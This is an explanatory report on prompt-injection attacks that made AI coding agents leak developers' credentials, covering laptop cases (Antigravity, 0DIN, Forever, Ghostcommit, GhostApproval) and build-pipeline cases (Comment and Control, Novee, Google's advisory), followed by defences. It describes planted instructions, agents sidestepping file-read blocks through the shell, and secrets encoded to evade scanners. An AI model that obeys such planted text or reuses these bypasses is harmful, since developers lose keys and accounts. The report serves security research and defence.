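In OpenAI's Codex, a sandbox limits what commands can do, and an approval policy determines when the agent has to ask to go beyond those limits. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends the "Auto" preset for folders under version control, where a developer can undo unwanted changes, and a read-only setting for other folders. Codex normally searches a stored index of the web that OpenAI maintains, rather than live pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to injected text, but it still treats the results as untrusted.

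The two standard settings compare as follows.

| | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with the Auto preset |
|---|---|---|
| Reading outside the project | Asks the first time a file tool does so; the developer can then allow all later reads | Reads almost anywhere without asking |
| Changing files outside the project | A second model usually decides | Asks the developer |
| Running commands | Runs read-only commands; a second model reviews most others | Runs them inside a sandbox |
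| Network access for commands | A second model reviews requests, with a default rule against sending out sensitive data | Off, unless the developer approves or enables it |
| Removing nearly all checks | bypassPermissions mode | Full access, which also removes the sandbox |

By default, both Codex and Claude Code can read many of the developer's credentials. They differ mainly in how they handle a command that tries to send those credentials somewhere. Codex blocks the connection until someone approves it, whereas Claude Code relies on a model to check whether the request is safe, unless the developer has turned on its sandbox.

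### What developers allow in practice

Many developers loosen the rules for their projects. UpGuard (2026), which sells security products, collected 18,470 Claude Code permission files from public GitHub repositories. Each file recorded what the agent could do in one project without asking. The figures below are for permissions that covered any use of a command.

| What the agent could do without asking | Share of files |
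|---|---|
| Search for files with the *find* program | 29.0% |
| Delete files | 22.2% |
| Exchange data with websites through *curl* | 21.3% |
| Send code changes to a remote repository | 19.7% |
| Run any Python program | 14.5% |
| Run any JavaScript program through Node.js | 14.4% |
| Start another shell | 2.6% |

Only 1.1 per cent of the files contained any rule that forbade something.

A developer who gives an agent general permission to run Python has in effect turned on auto-approve, because a Python program can open files, contact websites and start other programs. Permission to run *curl* is narrower but is enough for an attacker to send a secret out. UpGuard reports each permission separately, so its figures don't show how many developers had granted a dangerous combination.

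UpGuard points out that a rule letting the agent send code without asking, saved for a hobby project, could also let it change the developer's other repositories, including an employer's. The rule removes the approval step, but the command still uses all of the developer's access to GitHub. UpGuard compares the danger to Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that in 2025 infected developers' machines and then inserted itself into the open-source projects they worked on.

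The sample is large but probably not typical. Developers normally keep these files out of shared repositories, so the ones who published them may have been less experienced or less careful. Developers can also put prohibitions in a personal settings file that applies to all their projects, and UpGuard did not examine those files. The 1.1 per cent figure may therefore make developers look more careless than they are. The study also measured permissions, not attacks, and UpGuard has a commercial interest in presenting those permissions as dangerous.

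Anthropic has since reduced some of these risks. According to the current documentation, a general permission for *find* no longer covers using it to run other programs, which was UpGuard's concern. Auto mode also suspends broad permissions for Python and similar languages, so the second model reviews those commands again. Anthropic's list of suspended permissions does not include those for programs like *curl*, so old approvals for them probably still apply.

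### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave a simple test for whether an attacker could steal data through an AI agent. Simon Willison is the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". An agent is open to theft, he argued in June 2025, if it combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker can influence
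- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry the data away.

Willison was mainly concerned about people who connect an AI system to several tools that might each be harmless alone, such as one that reads private files and another that sends messages. He warned that MCP encourages people to mix tools this way, and that a vendor can't protect users from a combination they put together themselves. He advised against letting a system have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out all at once.

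A coding agent can meet the conditions without any such mixing. The shell provides the private data, since a command can read what the developer can read. If the shell has network access, it also provides a way to send that data out. The untrusted content is in the documentation, bug reports and error messages the agent reads as it works. The agent may fetch this content with the same shell, for example by downloading a web page.

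Willison notes that any web request can leak data, even one that loads an image, because the request itself can carry information to the server. A request that appears only to read a page could have a stolen token in its address. This makes it difficult to let an agent fetch things while forbidding it to send anything.

Of the three conditions, network access is probably the easiest for a coding agent to do without, at least part of the time. Developers can move some secrets elsewhere, but the agent still needs the source code, which may be confidential, and it has to read material that other people wrote. Many programming tasks need the internet only to install software or look something up. Anthropic warned in 2025 that without network isolation, a compromised agent could send out SSH keys. OpenAI restricts Codex's network access within its own company by allowing expected destinations,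 blocking unwanted ones and requiring approval for unfamiliar domains.

An agent can still leak data when its shell has no network access. In the Azure DevOps attack, the data left through an MCP service. A risk assessment therefore has to cover the agent's connected services as well as its shell.

Willison's conditions also cover only theft. An agent without an outside connection can still delete files or write harmful code into a project, as Codex did in NVIDIA's test. Meeting all three conditions makes theft possible but not certain. Willison thought in 2025 that an attacker could "easily trick" such an agent, but how often this works depends on the model and the checks around it.

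## How do attacks on a developer's own machine run, from text to stolen secret?

Between November 2025 and October 2026, researchers described four attacks in which planted text exposed a developer's credentials. The text came from a web page, a code repository, a downloaded file and an image. In each attack, the user asked for something ordinary, and the agent also did something that put a secret within the attacker's reach. Three were demonstrations. The fourth began with a file on a real customer's computer, and nobody knows how the file got there.

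### A web page: the Antigravity guide

PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes how a poisoned web page made the agent built into Antigravity, Google's code editor, leak a project's credentials. The agent ran on Google's Gemini model in this test. Willison (2025) drew attention to the attack in a piece with the same title on 25 November 2025, when the editor was new.

PromptArmor's researchers made a page that looked like a guide to connecting an application to Oracle's business software. Halfway down, they hid a passage in one-point type, too small for a person to notice. The passage described a fictitious tool for helping the user understand the integration. To use the tool, the agent had to collect the project's credentials and samples of its code, put them into a web address and open that address.

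The user gave Gemini the link and asked for help with the integration. Gemini read the page, looked through the code and tried to open the project's .env file. The harness blocked the attempt because the developer had listed the file in .gitignore, which names files that Git should leave out of the shared code. By default, Antigravity's file-reading tool can't open files on that list. Gemini then displayed the file with a shell command, which the rule on the file-reading tool did not cover. PromptArmor presents this workaround as Gemini's own.

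The file contained keys to an account with AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Gemini wrote a short program to encode the keys and the code samples so that they would fit in a web address. It then passed the address containing them to a browser subagent, a second agent that operates a web browser to test the application the first is building. Antigravity limits this browser to a list of approved sites, but Google's default list included a public service where anyone can create an address and see every request sent to it. Once the subagent opened the address, the attacker could read the keys in the service's log.

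The attack works only if the browser feature is on, although PromptArmor says it found three other ways to get data out that don't need the browser. The researchers accepted the settings that Antigravity recommends during installation, which let the agent decide when a person should review its plans and commands. A developer watching the agent might have stopped the attack, but PromptArmor considers this unlikely because Antigravity encourages users to run several agents in the background. PromptArmor gives no success rate, so the demonstration doesn't show how often Gemini would follow the page's instructions. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI products.

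Google warns users about data theft when they first open Antigravity. PromptArmor took the warning to mean that Google already knew of the risk, so it did not report the attack to the company. Antigravity's browser worked as Google had designed it, whereas Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes faulty browsers in five other coding assistants.

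### A repository that looks clean

Mozilla's 0DIN programme rewards people for finding security flaws in AI systems. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026), published in June 2026, describes the programme's test of Claude Code. Hall and Engelbrecht wanted to know whether an attacker could take over a developer's computer with a public repository that contained no malicious code.

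They presented their repository as a tool for putting applications online. As in many honest projects, the setup notes instructed new users to install some packages and then run an initialisation command once, and the program stopped with an error message naming that command until someone ran it.

The initialisation command started a script that fetched a short text through DNS from a name the attacker controlled, then ran the text as a shell command. DNS is the internet's directory of names. Computers mainly use it to find the numerical address behind a name such as a website's, but the owner of a name can also publish short texts there.

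The developer asked Claude Code to get the project running. The agent installed the packages, tried to start the program, read the error message and ran the command it contained. That command fetched and ran text that opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's server that lets the attacker type commands on the victim's computer. The developer saw only two lines of output, reporting that the tool was initialising and that the environment was ready.

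The attacker could now do whatever the developer's account allowed. Hall and Engelbrecht say the environment variables might contain secrets such as Anthropic, AWS and GitHub keys. The attacker could copy these through the open connection without the agent, so the model could not prevent the theft even if it detected the attack at this stage.

The claim that the repository contained no malicious code is slightly overstated. Its script ran unseen text from the internet as a command, and an experienced reviewer would probably have objected to that line. But the reviewer could not have told from the repository what the command would do. The attacker could publish a harmless command while people were checking the project, then replace it later without changing the repository.

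Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* reports that 0DIN recommends agents show what a command will execute, as well as the command itself. To do this here, the harness would have had to read the script, fetch the text it would run, and make sure the script then ran the same text.

The attack, which 0DIN calls indirect prompt injection, is close to conventional malware. The setup notes were visible and did not address an AI system, and a person who followed them would have opened the same connection. The agent made the attack easier by treating the error message as its next instruction and running the command before anyone had looked at the script. Hall and Engelbrecht give no success rate. They describe the setup command as already authorised. A developer who approved each step would have had one chance to stop the attack, but a request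 to initialise a new project would hardly have looked alarming.

### A file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (October 2026) describes an attack that the company's software for monitoring AI agents interrupted on a customer's computer. A coding agent had tried to install function-color, a malicious package from npm, the public library of JavaScript code. The instruction to do so came from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent had started its session.

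David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, notes that the software stopped the agent before any of the package's code ran, and that Forever could not determine how the file had arrived. The case therefore shows that an agent outside a laboratory began to follow a planted file, but not that anyone lost a credential or that a website delivered the file.

A website could have delivered the file, though. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* explains that a page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click or permission request. Operating systems ask the user before running a program from the internet, but this protection doesn't cover plain text files. According to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*, the news site BleepingComputer checked a demonstration of this step with a harmless file.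 An agent that browses the web on its own could also visit such a page and download the instructions it later follows.

The attack still depends on someone starting an agent in the Downloads folder. About half of Forever's customers do this at least occasionally, and Clubic reports more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started there. These figures cover one company's customers and may not be typical, but they suggest the habit is fairly common.

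#### The test on Codex

The researchers tried the customer's file on Codex in an isolated virtual machine. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, and it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. The researchers could then give Codex any task, and before starting it, Codex added the attacker's server to its own settings and installed the package. Help Net Security reports that this worked in more than 90 per cent of attempts.

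The file was a 13-kilobyte document that read like ordinary engineering guidelines. Its length and dull tone apparently helped the attack, since Codex refused a short request to install the package. In most tests the researchers replaced the malware with a harmless program that opened a calculator, and they ran the real package only once. The tests therefore measured how often Codex would run an attacker's code. Malicious code could have looked for any credential its permissions let it read.

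It is unclear how much a developer's settings would have changed the result. Under the Auto preset, changing the settings and downloading the package should both have needed the developer's approval. Help Net Security does not report which settings the researchers used or whether anyone approved these steps.

#### The test on Claude Code

Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers had to devise a different attack. In their own CLAUDE.md file, they asked the agent to save a small change to its settings and presented the change as the address of a company's internal gateway. Once the agent saved it, Claude Code would send its requests to the attacker's server instead of Anthropic's.

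Backslash Security's *Your Claude Code Token Might End Somewhere You Don't Expect* (2026) explains why this exposes a credential. Some companies legitimately use the setting to route all their AI traffic through their own server. Claude Code sends its requests to whatever address the setting contains, and each request includes the user's sign-in token. The model can therefore expose the token just by changing the address, without reading the token, because the harness sends it. Forever's researchers used a captured token to take over the account.

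| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | The customer's file, mostly tested with a harmless substitute for the malware | A new file written by the researchers |
| What the agent had to do | Add a server to its settings and install a package | Save a new address for its requests |
| What the attacker gained first | Code running on the computer | The user's login token |
| Reported success rate | More than 90% | About 50% |

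Claude Code's rate was about half of Codex's, but this doesn't measure their relative vulnerability because the agents received different files and had to do different things. A fair comparison would require equivalent files and counting the same result. In a variant of the Claude Code attack, the file was also designed to make the agent start a helper that immediately connected through the attacker's server. This let the researchers run code in the same session in about a fifth of tests. Running code in the same session is closer to the result they counted for Codex, but they achieved it in a different way.

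News reports also disagree about what the 50 per cent means. Help Net Security describes it as how often Claude Code made the change to its settings. Clubic describes it as the share of trials that completed the whole attack, including commands from the attacker's server. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) applies it to the handling of remote code. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* that nobody has independently checked Forever's figures and that Forever's article partly advertises its own product.

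### An image: Ghostcommit

Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes a demonstration by the academic ASSET Research Group. The group put instructions inside an image and used an AGENTS.md file to direct the agent to it. The attacker submits both files in a pull request and waits for a maintainer to accept them.

The AGENTS.md file appears to describe the project's coding conventions and to include the image as a reference. Human reviewers concentrate on the code. Rankiteo's *CodeRabbit and GitHub* reports that the automated reviewers didn't examine the image either, so the instructions didn't need to be elaborately disguised.

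The hidden instructions take effect only when a developer asks a coding agent to write some routine part of the program, perhaps weeks later. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes how the agent then reads the conventions, opens the image and follows the instructions in it. The agent copies the contents of the developer's .env file into a new source file as a list of whole numbers. Computers store every character as a number, so the list preserves the file exactly.

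The developer then commits the new code (saves it in the project's history) and publishes it with the rest of the work. The attacker reads the numbers in the public repository and turns them back into text. A secret scanner, a program that searches code for passwords and keys, finds nothing because it doesn't convert lists of numbers into text.

For this to work, a maintainer has to accept the original pull request without noticing the problem, and the developer has to publish a file without questioning the long, unexplained list of numbers in it. The .env file must also hold real credentials, and the attacker must be able to read the repository. Open-source projects meet the last condition by definition. In a company's private repository, the attacker would need an account or some other way to see the code.

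#### The same model in different harnesses

The group tested several combinations of harness and model ten times each. The agents in Cursor and Antigravity wrote the secrets into the code when running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Claude Code, running the same model, recognised the instruction as malicious and refused to follow it, according to DCOD's *Ghostcommit* (2026). Rankiteo reports that Cursor and Antigravity also leaked secrets with Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

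Both accounts conclude that the harness, not the model, determined whether the attack succeeded. The Sonnet results do show that the harness matters. It supplies the standing instructions, controls how an image reaches the model and limits which files the model can open. The comparison doesn't show which of these made the difference.

But another result suggests that the model matters too. In Antigravity, Sonnet had leaked the secret, whereas Claude Opus, a larger Anthropic model, wrote it into a file, then recognised the attack and deleted the file. Deleting the file would help only if nobody had committed it, because Git keeps earlier versions.

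Ten runs are enough to show a large difference between two harnesses but not to show that one of them is safe. An attack that succeeds in a quarter of runs would still fail all ten about 6 per cent of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06).

### Ways out of the machine

After getting an agent to find a secret, the attacker still has to receive it. In the Antigravity attack, the secret left the machine in a web request, which is probably the simplest way. An agent can make such a request without a browser. 0DIN's *Faking the Pipeline* describes a second attack on Antigravity, in which the attacker disguised instructions in a web page's title as a damaged build log and a recovery procedure. The agent read an API key from its environment variables and displayed a "verification" image in the chat. The image's address contained the key, so Antigravity sent the key to the attacker's server when it tried to load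 the image.

An earlier attack on the coding agent Amp also sent data out through image rendering. Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code* describes an attack with instructions at the start of a source file, and notes that Amp's maker, Sourcegraph, quickly fixed the problem after a report in June 2025. The chat window makes the request for the image, so a network limit that covers only shell commands would not necessarily stop it.

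Secrets can also leave the machine through DNS lookups. In 0DIN's test of Claude Code, the lookup only brought in the attacker's command, and the secrets would have left through the reverse shell. But an attacker who owns a domain can run the server that answers lookups for it, and that server receives the full name being looked up. If a program looks up a name in that domain that contains a secret, the attacker gets the secret. A network that blocks most web traffic may still allow DNS lookups, because almost every program needs them.

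In Ghostcommit, the developer published the secret through the same GitHub connection they used for all their work, and the attack itself sent nothing to the attacker. As in the Azure DevOps attack, blocking unfamiliar addresses does not help, so a defender has to notice the secret in the code.

Secret scanners are supposed to catch leaked credentials, but they miss many even when nobody is hiding them. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in Claude Code settings files on public GitHub pages. When developers approved commands containing passwords or keys and chose not to be asked again, Claude Code saved the whole command. Scanners look for typical features of a key, such as a known prefix or a long random string, so they often overlook a password that is an ordinary word in a command, and a secret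 written as a list of numbers looks even less like a key.

The changed service address in the Claude Code test is perhaps the hardest exfiltration route to recognise. A coding agent contacts its model all day and sends a token with every request, so only the destination is unusual. Because some companies use their own gateways, an unfamiliar destination isn't proof of an attack. If the attacker's server forwarded the requests to the real model, the developer might not notice any change in how the agent worked.

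### Why settings outlast the session

Text in an agent's context affects only the current session, because each new session starts with a fresh context. But if the agent changes a settings file during the session, the harness reads that file at the next start, and the attacker doesn't have to persuade the model again.

In Forever's Codex test, the agent changed the settings for the whole computer. Mynavi News reports that every later session loaded the attacker's server, even in other folders. Deleting the AGENTS.md file from Downloads would not have removed the server. The change to Claude Code applied only to later sessions in the same folder, but it gave the attacker more control over them, because the attacker's server could pose as the model and tell Claude Code to run commands with its sandbox off.

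Attackers have also changed settings without persuading a model first. Techzine's *OpenAI Codex CLI contained dangerous MCP security gap* describes a flaw that the security company Check Point found in Codex in 2025. A project's settings could make Codex run a command every time it started, without asking the developer. An attacker could submit harmless settings and replace them after the project had accepted them, because Codex did not check whether the command had changed. OpenAI fixed the flaw within two weeks. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) reports related flaws in Claude Code that let a project's settings run commands and steal the developer's Anthropic API key.

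Fixing such flaws stops a project from changing the settings by itself, but an agent with permission to edit them can still do so if it treats the change as part of its task.

Attackers can also target files that do not belong to the agent. In July 2026 the security company Wiz described GhostApproval, an attack on six coding assistants (The Hacker News, *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code*, 2026). A malicious repository contained a link, disguised as a project settings file, to a file elsewhere on the computer. The README contained instructions for the agent to add a line to the supposed settings file, which changed the linked file. In one version, that file was the list of keys that may log in to the computer over SSH, so the attacker could later log in without a password if the machine accepted SSH connections. In another, it was a file that the shell runs whenever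 the developer opens a terminal. Both changes would remain after the coding agent was uninstalled.

The approval request did not protect the developer because it named the harmless-looking file instead of the one the agent would change. Three of the vendors had fixed this by the time Wiz published its findings, and current versions of Claude Code warn about such links. Wiz had seen no sign of the method in real attacks.

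Ordinary malware already uses agents' settings to stay on a computer. *I handed Claude Code the keys*, a developer's personal account, describes a 2026 worm that added start-up commands to the settings of Claude Code and VS Code, so that its code would run whenever the developer opened the project or began a session in it.

Replacing a stolen token does not end the theft if Claude Code still sends its requests to the attacker's server, because the next request will deliver the new token too. Everything-PR's *Claude Code Trust Flaw Enables Persistent MCP Token Theft* reports that the security company Mitiga Labs demonstrated this with tokens for services connected through MCP. A malicious package changed one settings file, and the attacker kept receiving tokens after the user had replaced them. A developer therefore has to correct the settings before replacing the token. If function-color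 or another malicious package has run, those two steps are not enough, and Forever's researchers advise treating the whole computer as compromised.

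## What changes when the agent runs in a build pipeline?

A build pipeline is a set of automated jobs that test, review or publish code on a server. The server usually exists for only one job, so an attacker can't change its settings and wait for the next session, as they could on a developer's computer. But the job may hold credentials for a whole project, and on a public project a stranger can sometimes start it just by posting something.

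### How a job receives its secrets

Most of the published attacks involve GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running such jobs. A project's maintainers put a configuration file, called a workflow, in the repository to list the jobs and the events that start them, such as a new issue, a comment or a pull request. GitHub normally runs each job on a fresh virtual machine, but Microsoft notes that some organisations supply their own machines, which may last longer.

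A fresh machine has no browser profile or personal SSH folder to steal from. The maintainers store the project's secrets in its GitHub settings, and the workflow specifies which of them a job receives, often as environment variables. According to Microsoft, these can include cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and API keys for other companies' services. GitHub also issues the job a token that lets it read the repository and, if the maintainers allow it, change code or post comments. This token normally expires when the job ends. An API key works until someone revokes it, so it is usually more useful to a thief.

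Maintainers typically add an agent to a workflow with an "action", a ready-made component from the agent's vendor. Anthropic's Claude Code Action, for example, builds a prompt from the text of an issue or pull request and starts Claude on the server. The agent also needs an API key to call its model, so even one that only sorts bug reports usually has a secret on the same machine.

### How a pipeline differs from a laptop

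In the Sentry attack, the attacker had to wait for a developer to ask an agent about the false report. In a pipeline, posting the malicious text can start the agent. If the first attempt fails, the attacker can post again. The workflow file is also public, so the attacker can check in advance which tools the agent has and where its output will go.

Nobody is present to approve commands while the job runs, so the vendor or the maintainers have to decide beforehand which commands are safe, or turn on auto-approve. A developer at a laptop might notice an odd request, but a maintainer might not read what the agent did until the next morning.

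The job also often publishes the agent's answer automatically, as a comment, a log entry or a proposed code change. On a public project anyone can read these, so an attacker can collect any secret they contain, as in the Azure DevOps attack.

### Secrets in a pull request comment

*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes how text in issues and pull requests made three widely used agents disclose secrets. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, found the problem in an Anthropic product, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test agents from Google and GitHub. He published the findings on 15 April 2026. The title is a pun on "command and control", the channel an attacker uses to direct hijacked computers, because GitHub served as that channel in these attacks.

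Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review action checks pull requests for security flaws. It copied the pull request's title straight into the prompt, did not restrict the agent's tools and passed all the job's environment variables to the agent. Guan opened a pull request with instructions in its title. Claude ran the commands they contained, found an Anthropic API key and a GitHub token, and reported both as a "security finding", which the action posted as a comment. The secrets also appeared in the job's log, which maintainers rarely check.

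Google's Gemini CLI Action responds to issues. Researchers put instructions in an issue's title, then added more strongly worded ones in comments. Gemini then posted its own API key where anyone could read it.

GitHub's Copilot agent was harder to attack because GitHub had added three protections outside the model. These removed sensitive variables before shell commands ran, scanned the agent's changes for recognisable tokens and blocked connections to most outside addresses. Guan wrote an issue containing a harmless debugging request and hid instructions in an HTML comment. Somebody then had to assign the issue to Copilot, but they would see only the debugging request.

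All three protections failed. The agent ran a command that recovered the secrets from other programs on the server, which still had them. It saved the secrets to a file, encoded so that the scanner did not recognise them, and put the file in a pull request. The network restriction had to allow the pull request because the agent's job is to send changes to GitHub.

| | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | Copilot agent |
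|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text | Pull request title | Issue title and comments | Hidden comment in an issue |
| What started the agent | Opening the pull request | Posting on the issue | Someone assigning the issue to Copilot |
| Secrets disclosed | Anthropic API key and GitHub token | Gemini API key | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens and a Copilot token |
| Where they appeared | Comment and job log | Public post on the issue | File in a pull request |
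| Bounty | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |

Guan gives no success rates, and not every project that uses these agents is exposed. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs triggered by a pull request from a fork, which is a contributor's own copy of the project. An outsider could therefore use the pull request attack only where the maintainers had overridden this default, as some do. The default does not protect jobs triggered by a new issue. GitHub's removal of HTML comments should stop the version of the Copilot attack that Guan demonstrated. Some of the stolen GitHub tokens may have expired before an attacker could use them.

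Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity but told Guan that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic blocked the program he had used to find the secrets and added warnings to its documentation. Guan points out that other programs could find the same information. GitHub first closed his report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan then showed from Copilot's code that GitHub had tried to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid him, but described the problem as an existing limitation of the design.

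None of the companies published a security advisory or requested a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws), according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. Projects that had locked their workflow to an older version therefore received no official notice to update.

### Secrets hidden from only one tool

Claude Code Action, a more general Anthropic product than the security reviewer, had a gap similar to Copilot's. Microsoft's researchers began examining it after they saw injection attempts in public repositories. When outsiders could start the agent, the action ran shell commands in a sandbox with the secrets removed, but the harness's file-reading tool ran outside that sandbox, in a process that still had the secrets. This is the reverse of the Antigravity attack, which used the shell to get around a restriction on the file tool.

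In Microsoft's laboratory test, the planted text presented the theft as a compliance review and made the agent alter the API key before printing it, so neither Claude's caution about secrets nor GitHub's scanner stopped the leak. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it within a week by blocking the file tool's access to the sensitive system files.

Anthropic and GitHub had both tried to hide the secrets from commands while keeping them on the same machine. That requires the vendor to find every way a tool could reach them. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* adds that some jobs create credential files as they run, and that models do not recognise these files as sensitive. A model that refuses to print an obvious API key might still print one of these files.

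### Safe decisions that combine into a leak

Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes tests by Elad Meged, an engineer at the security company Novee. He tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the vendors' own repositories, with the settings the vendors shipped or recommended. Meged argues that prompt injection only delivered the attacks, and that the flaws were in how each harness determined what to trust. A harness might approve a command because the command only reads a file, then publish its output by default. Each step is reasonable by itself, but together they can put a secret on a public page.

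Anthropic's workflow let someone start Claude by mentioning it in an issue. Since nobody was there to approve commands, Anthropic approved some in advance and wrote 23 checks to catch dangerous ones. *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, an attendee's notes on Meged's conference talk, describes three successive attacks on this setup.

In the first case, an approved command could start another program. The checks looked for suspicious characters and found none, so the agent ran the command and the job's secrets left the server. Anthropic then removed most of the shell commands.

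Meged next found that Claude Code let certain read-only commands run without approval, some of which could read files outside the project. Anthropic initially replied that it had never intended the restriction on reading as a security barrier. But the workflow also published the agent's tool results in a job report, so anything the agent read could become public. Anthropic blocked this way of leaking data.

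The last attack used Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages. The tool could contact about 98 sites without asking for permission, most of them sites where developers read documentation or download software. Anyone can publish material on at least one of these sites. The agent encoded the secret in its requests to the attacker's pages there, and the attacker recovered it from public information about those requests. The secret left through an approved site, as it did in the Antigravity attack.

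Meged says each fix closed the hole he had reported, but he also learned from it where to look next. Anthropic paid a bounty each time. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026) reports that one of the three flaws now has a CVE number and was not easy to exploit, because the attacker also had to misuse an outside service.

#### OpenAI's two agents

OpenAI's workflow for handling duplicate issues had a more careful design. One agent read and classified the issue without access to a GitHub token. Ordinary code then checked the classification, and another agent with a token applied the label.

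The agent that classified issues and the agent that labelled them worked in the same folder. Text in an issue could steer the classifying agent into writing an AGENTS.md file there. OpenAI's sandbox protected certain files from changes, but not this one. The labelling agent then loaded the file as its own instructions. The check between the two agents examined only the classification, so it didn't detect the file.

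The attacker in this case had only written an issue, so OpenAI's reply to NVIDIA's AGENTS.md test, that the attacker could already run code, does not apply. The instruction file gave the attacker influence over an agent with a token. The reports mention a stolen credential in Anthropic's case but not in this one.

OpenAI split the work into two jobs with separate copies of the project, made the sandbox read-only, and added AGENTS.md to the protected files. According to Mynavi News, all three vendors had fixed the flaws before Novee published its findings in August 2026. Novee has a commercial interest in the subject because Meged builds AI agents that test companies' security, but the vendors' bounties and fixes support the technical findings.

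### Google's advisory

Google published an advisory on Gemini CLI on 24 April 2026, nine days after Guan's article. The advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces, credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. It covers two flaws and has the highest possible severity rating, 10.0.

When Gemini CLI ran without a user present, it automatically trusted the folder it was working in and loaded the folder's settings and environment variables. If the folder contained an outsider's pull request, harmful settings could run code on the server without the model reading or obeying anything.

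The other flaw did involve prompt injection. Maintainers could give Gemini a list of the shell commands it was allowed to run, and Google recommended a strict list for workflows that sort issues submitted by the public. In auto-approve mode, the harness ignored the details of that list, so Gemini could run any command even if the maintainer had allowed only one harmless one.

According to the notes on Meged's talk, Google's own issue-sorting workflow kept secrets in a process that the agent's commands could inspect, much as Copilot had. Someone with no special access to the project could therefore have opened an issue and obtained the secrets and permission to change Gemini CLI's code. Mynavi News says altered versions could then have reached companies that use Gemini CLI, but does not report that this happened.

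Daelman, of the security company Aikido, reports an earlier fix to the same repository. Aikido found that untrusted text could reach an agent with privileged tools there, and Google patched the workflow within four days. The patch did not prevent the problems that Meged later demonstrated.

The 10.0 rating means that an attacker could cause severe damage over the internet without special privileges or help from a victim. It does not measure how often Gemini would follow planted instructions.

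Google fixed both flaws in Gemini CLI 0.39.1. The tool now requires maintainers to mark a folder as trusted before it loads the folder's settings, and it enforces the command list in auto-approve mode. Google warns that the update may break some workflows, sometimes without an error message. Most projects receive the new version automatically, but maintainers who specified an older version have to change it themselves. Maintainers whose workflows read untrusted text also have to follow Google's separate advice on securing those workflows, because marking a folder as trusted does not make its contents safe.

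### Keeping outsiders' text away from secrets

Microsoft recommends the "Agents Rule of Two", under which a workflow should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The rule is close to Willison's three conditions, but it also covers damage to a project. An agent that sorts public bug reports has to read untrusted text, so its maintainers must limit one of the other two.

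#### Who can start the agent

A workflow can require a project member's request before it starts the agent. Rankiteo's *GitHub, Anthropic and Google* reports that Anthropic now recommends requiring a maintainer's approval for outside contributions. This stops outsiders from starting the agent at will, but they can still write the text it reads, because a member may ask the agent to examine an outsider's issue, as happened in the Copilot attack.

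The restriction also has to work as the maintainers intended. Wiz found that some non-default settings let any outsider start the agent. It also found misconfigured workflows in repositories with more than 200,000 stars in total, but star counts are a poor measure of how common the mistake is, because a few popular projects could account for most of them. Gemini CLI's repository alone has more than 100,000.

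#### What the agent holds

Maintainers can give the agent's job a read-only GitHub token, which prevents the agent from changing the code. A thief would gain little by stealing this token from a public project, but on a private project it could expose the source code. An agent that posts its own review needs permission to write comments, which also gives it a place to publish a secret.

A read-only token does not protect other secrets in the job. Keys for publishing packages or managing cloud servers should therefore not be available to any job that reads outsiders' text. The key for the model is harder to remove because the agent can't work without it. Microsoft advises using a different key for each workflow and watching for unusual activity, such as requests from new addresses. A stolen key then affects only one workflow, and the maintainers have a better chance of noticing the theft.

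Guan recommends listing the few tools an agent needs and blocking everything else, because a list of forbidden programs will always miss some. An agent that reviews code may not need a shell at all. Google's flaw shows that maintainers should also test whether the harness enforces the list.

#### Separate jobs for reading and writing

Some tasks require both reading untrusted text and changing the project. Maintainers can split such a task between two jobs on separate machines. To label a bug report, for instance, an agent in the first job reads the report and picks a label, but has no GitHub token that can change anything. The second job, which runs ordinary code instead of a model, checks that the label is on a fixed list and applies it. A malicious report could still get the wrong label, but it could not make the second job publish a secret.

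This protection depends on what passes between the jobs. If the second job also uses a model and reads a summary from the first, that summary may contain the attacker's instructions. Mynavi News relays advice not to let stages share a writable folder, and to treat any file from an earlier stage as untrusted until it has been verified.

The method works better for labels than for bug fixes, because a bug fix is code, and checking it against a fixed list can't establish whether it is safe. A person can review the code before it enters the project, but the pipeline may run it in tests before that review. The job that tests the code should therefore not have valuable secrets either.

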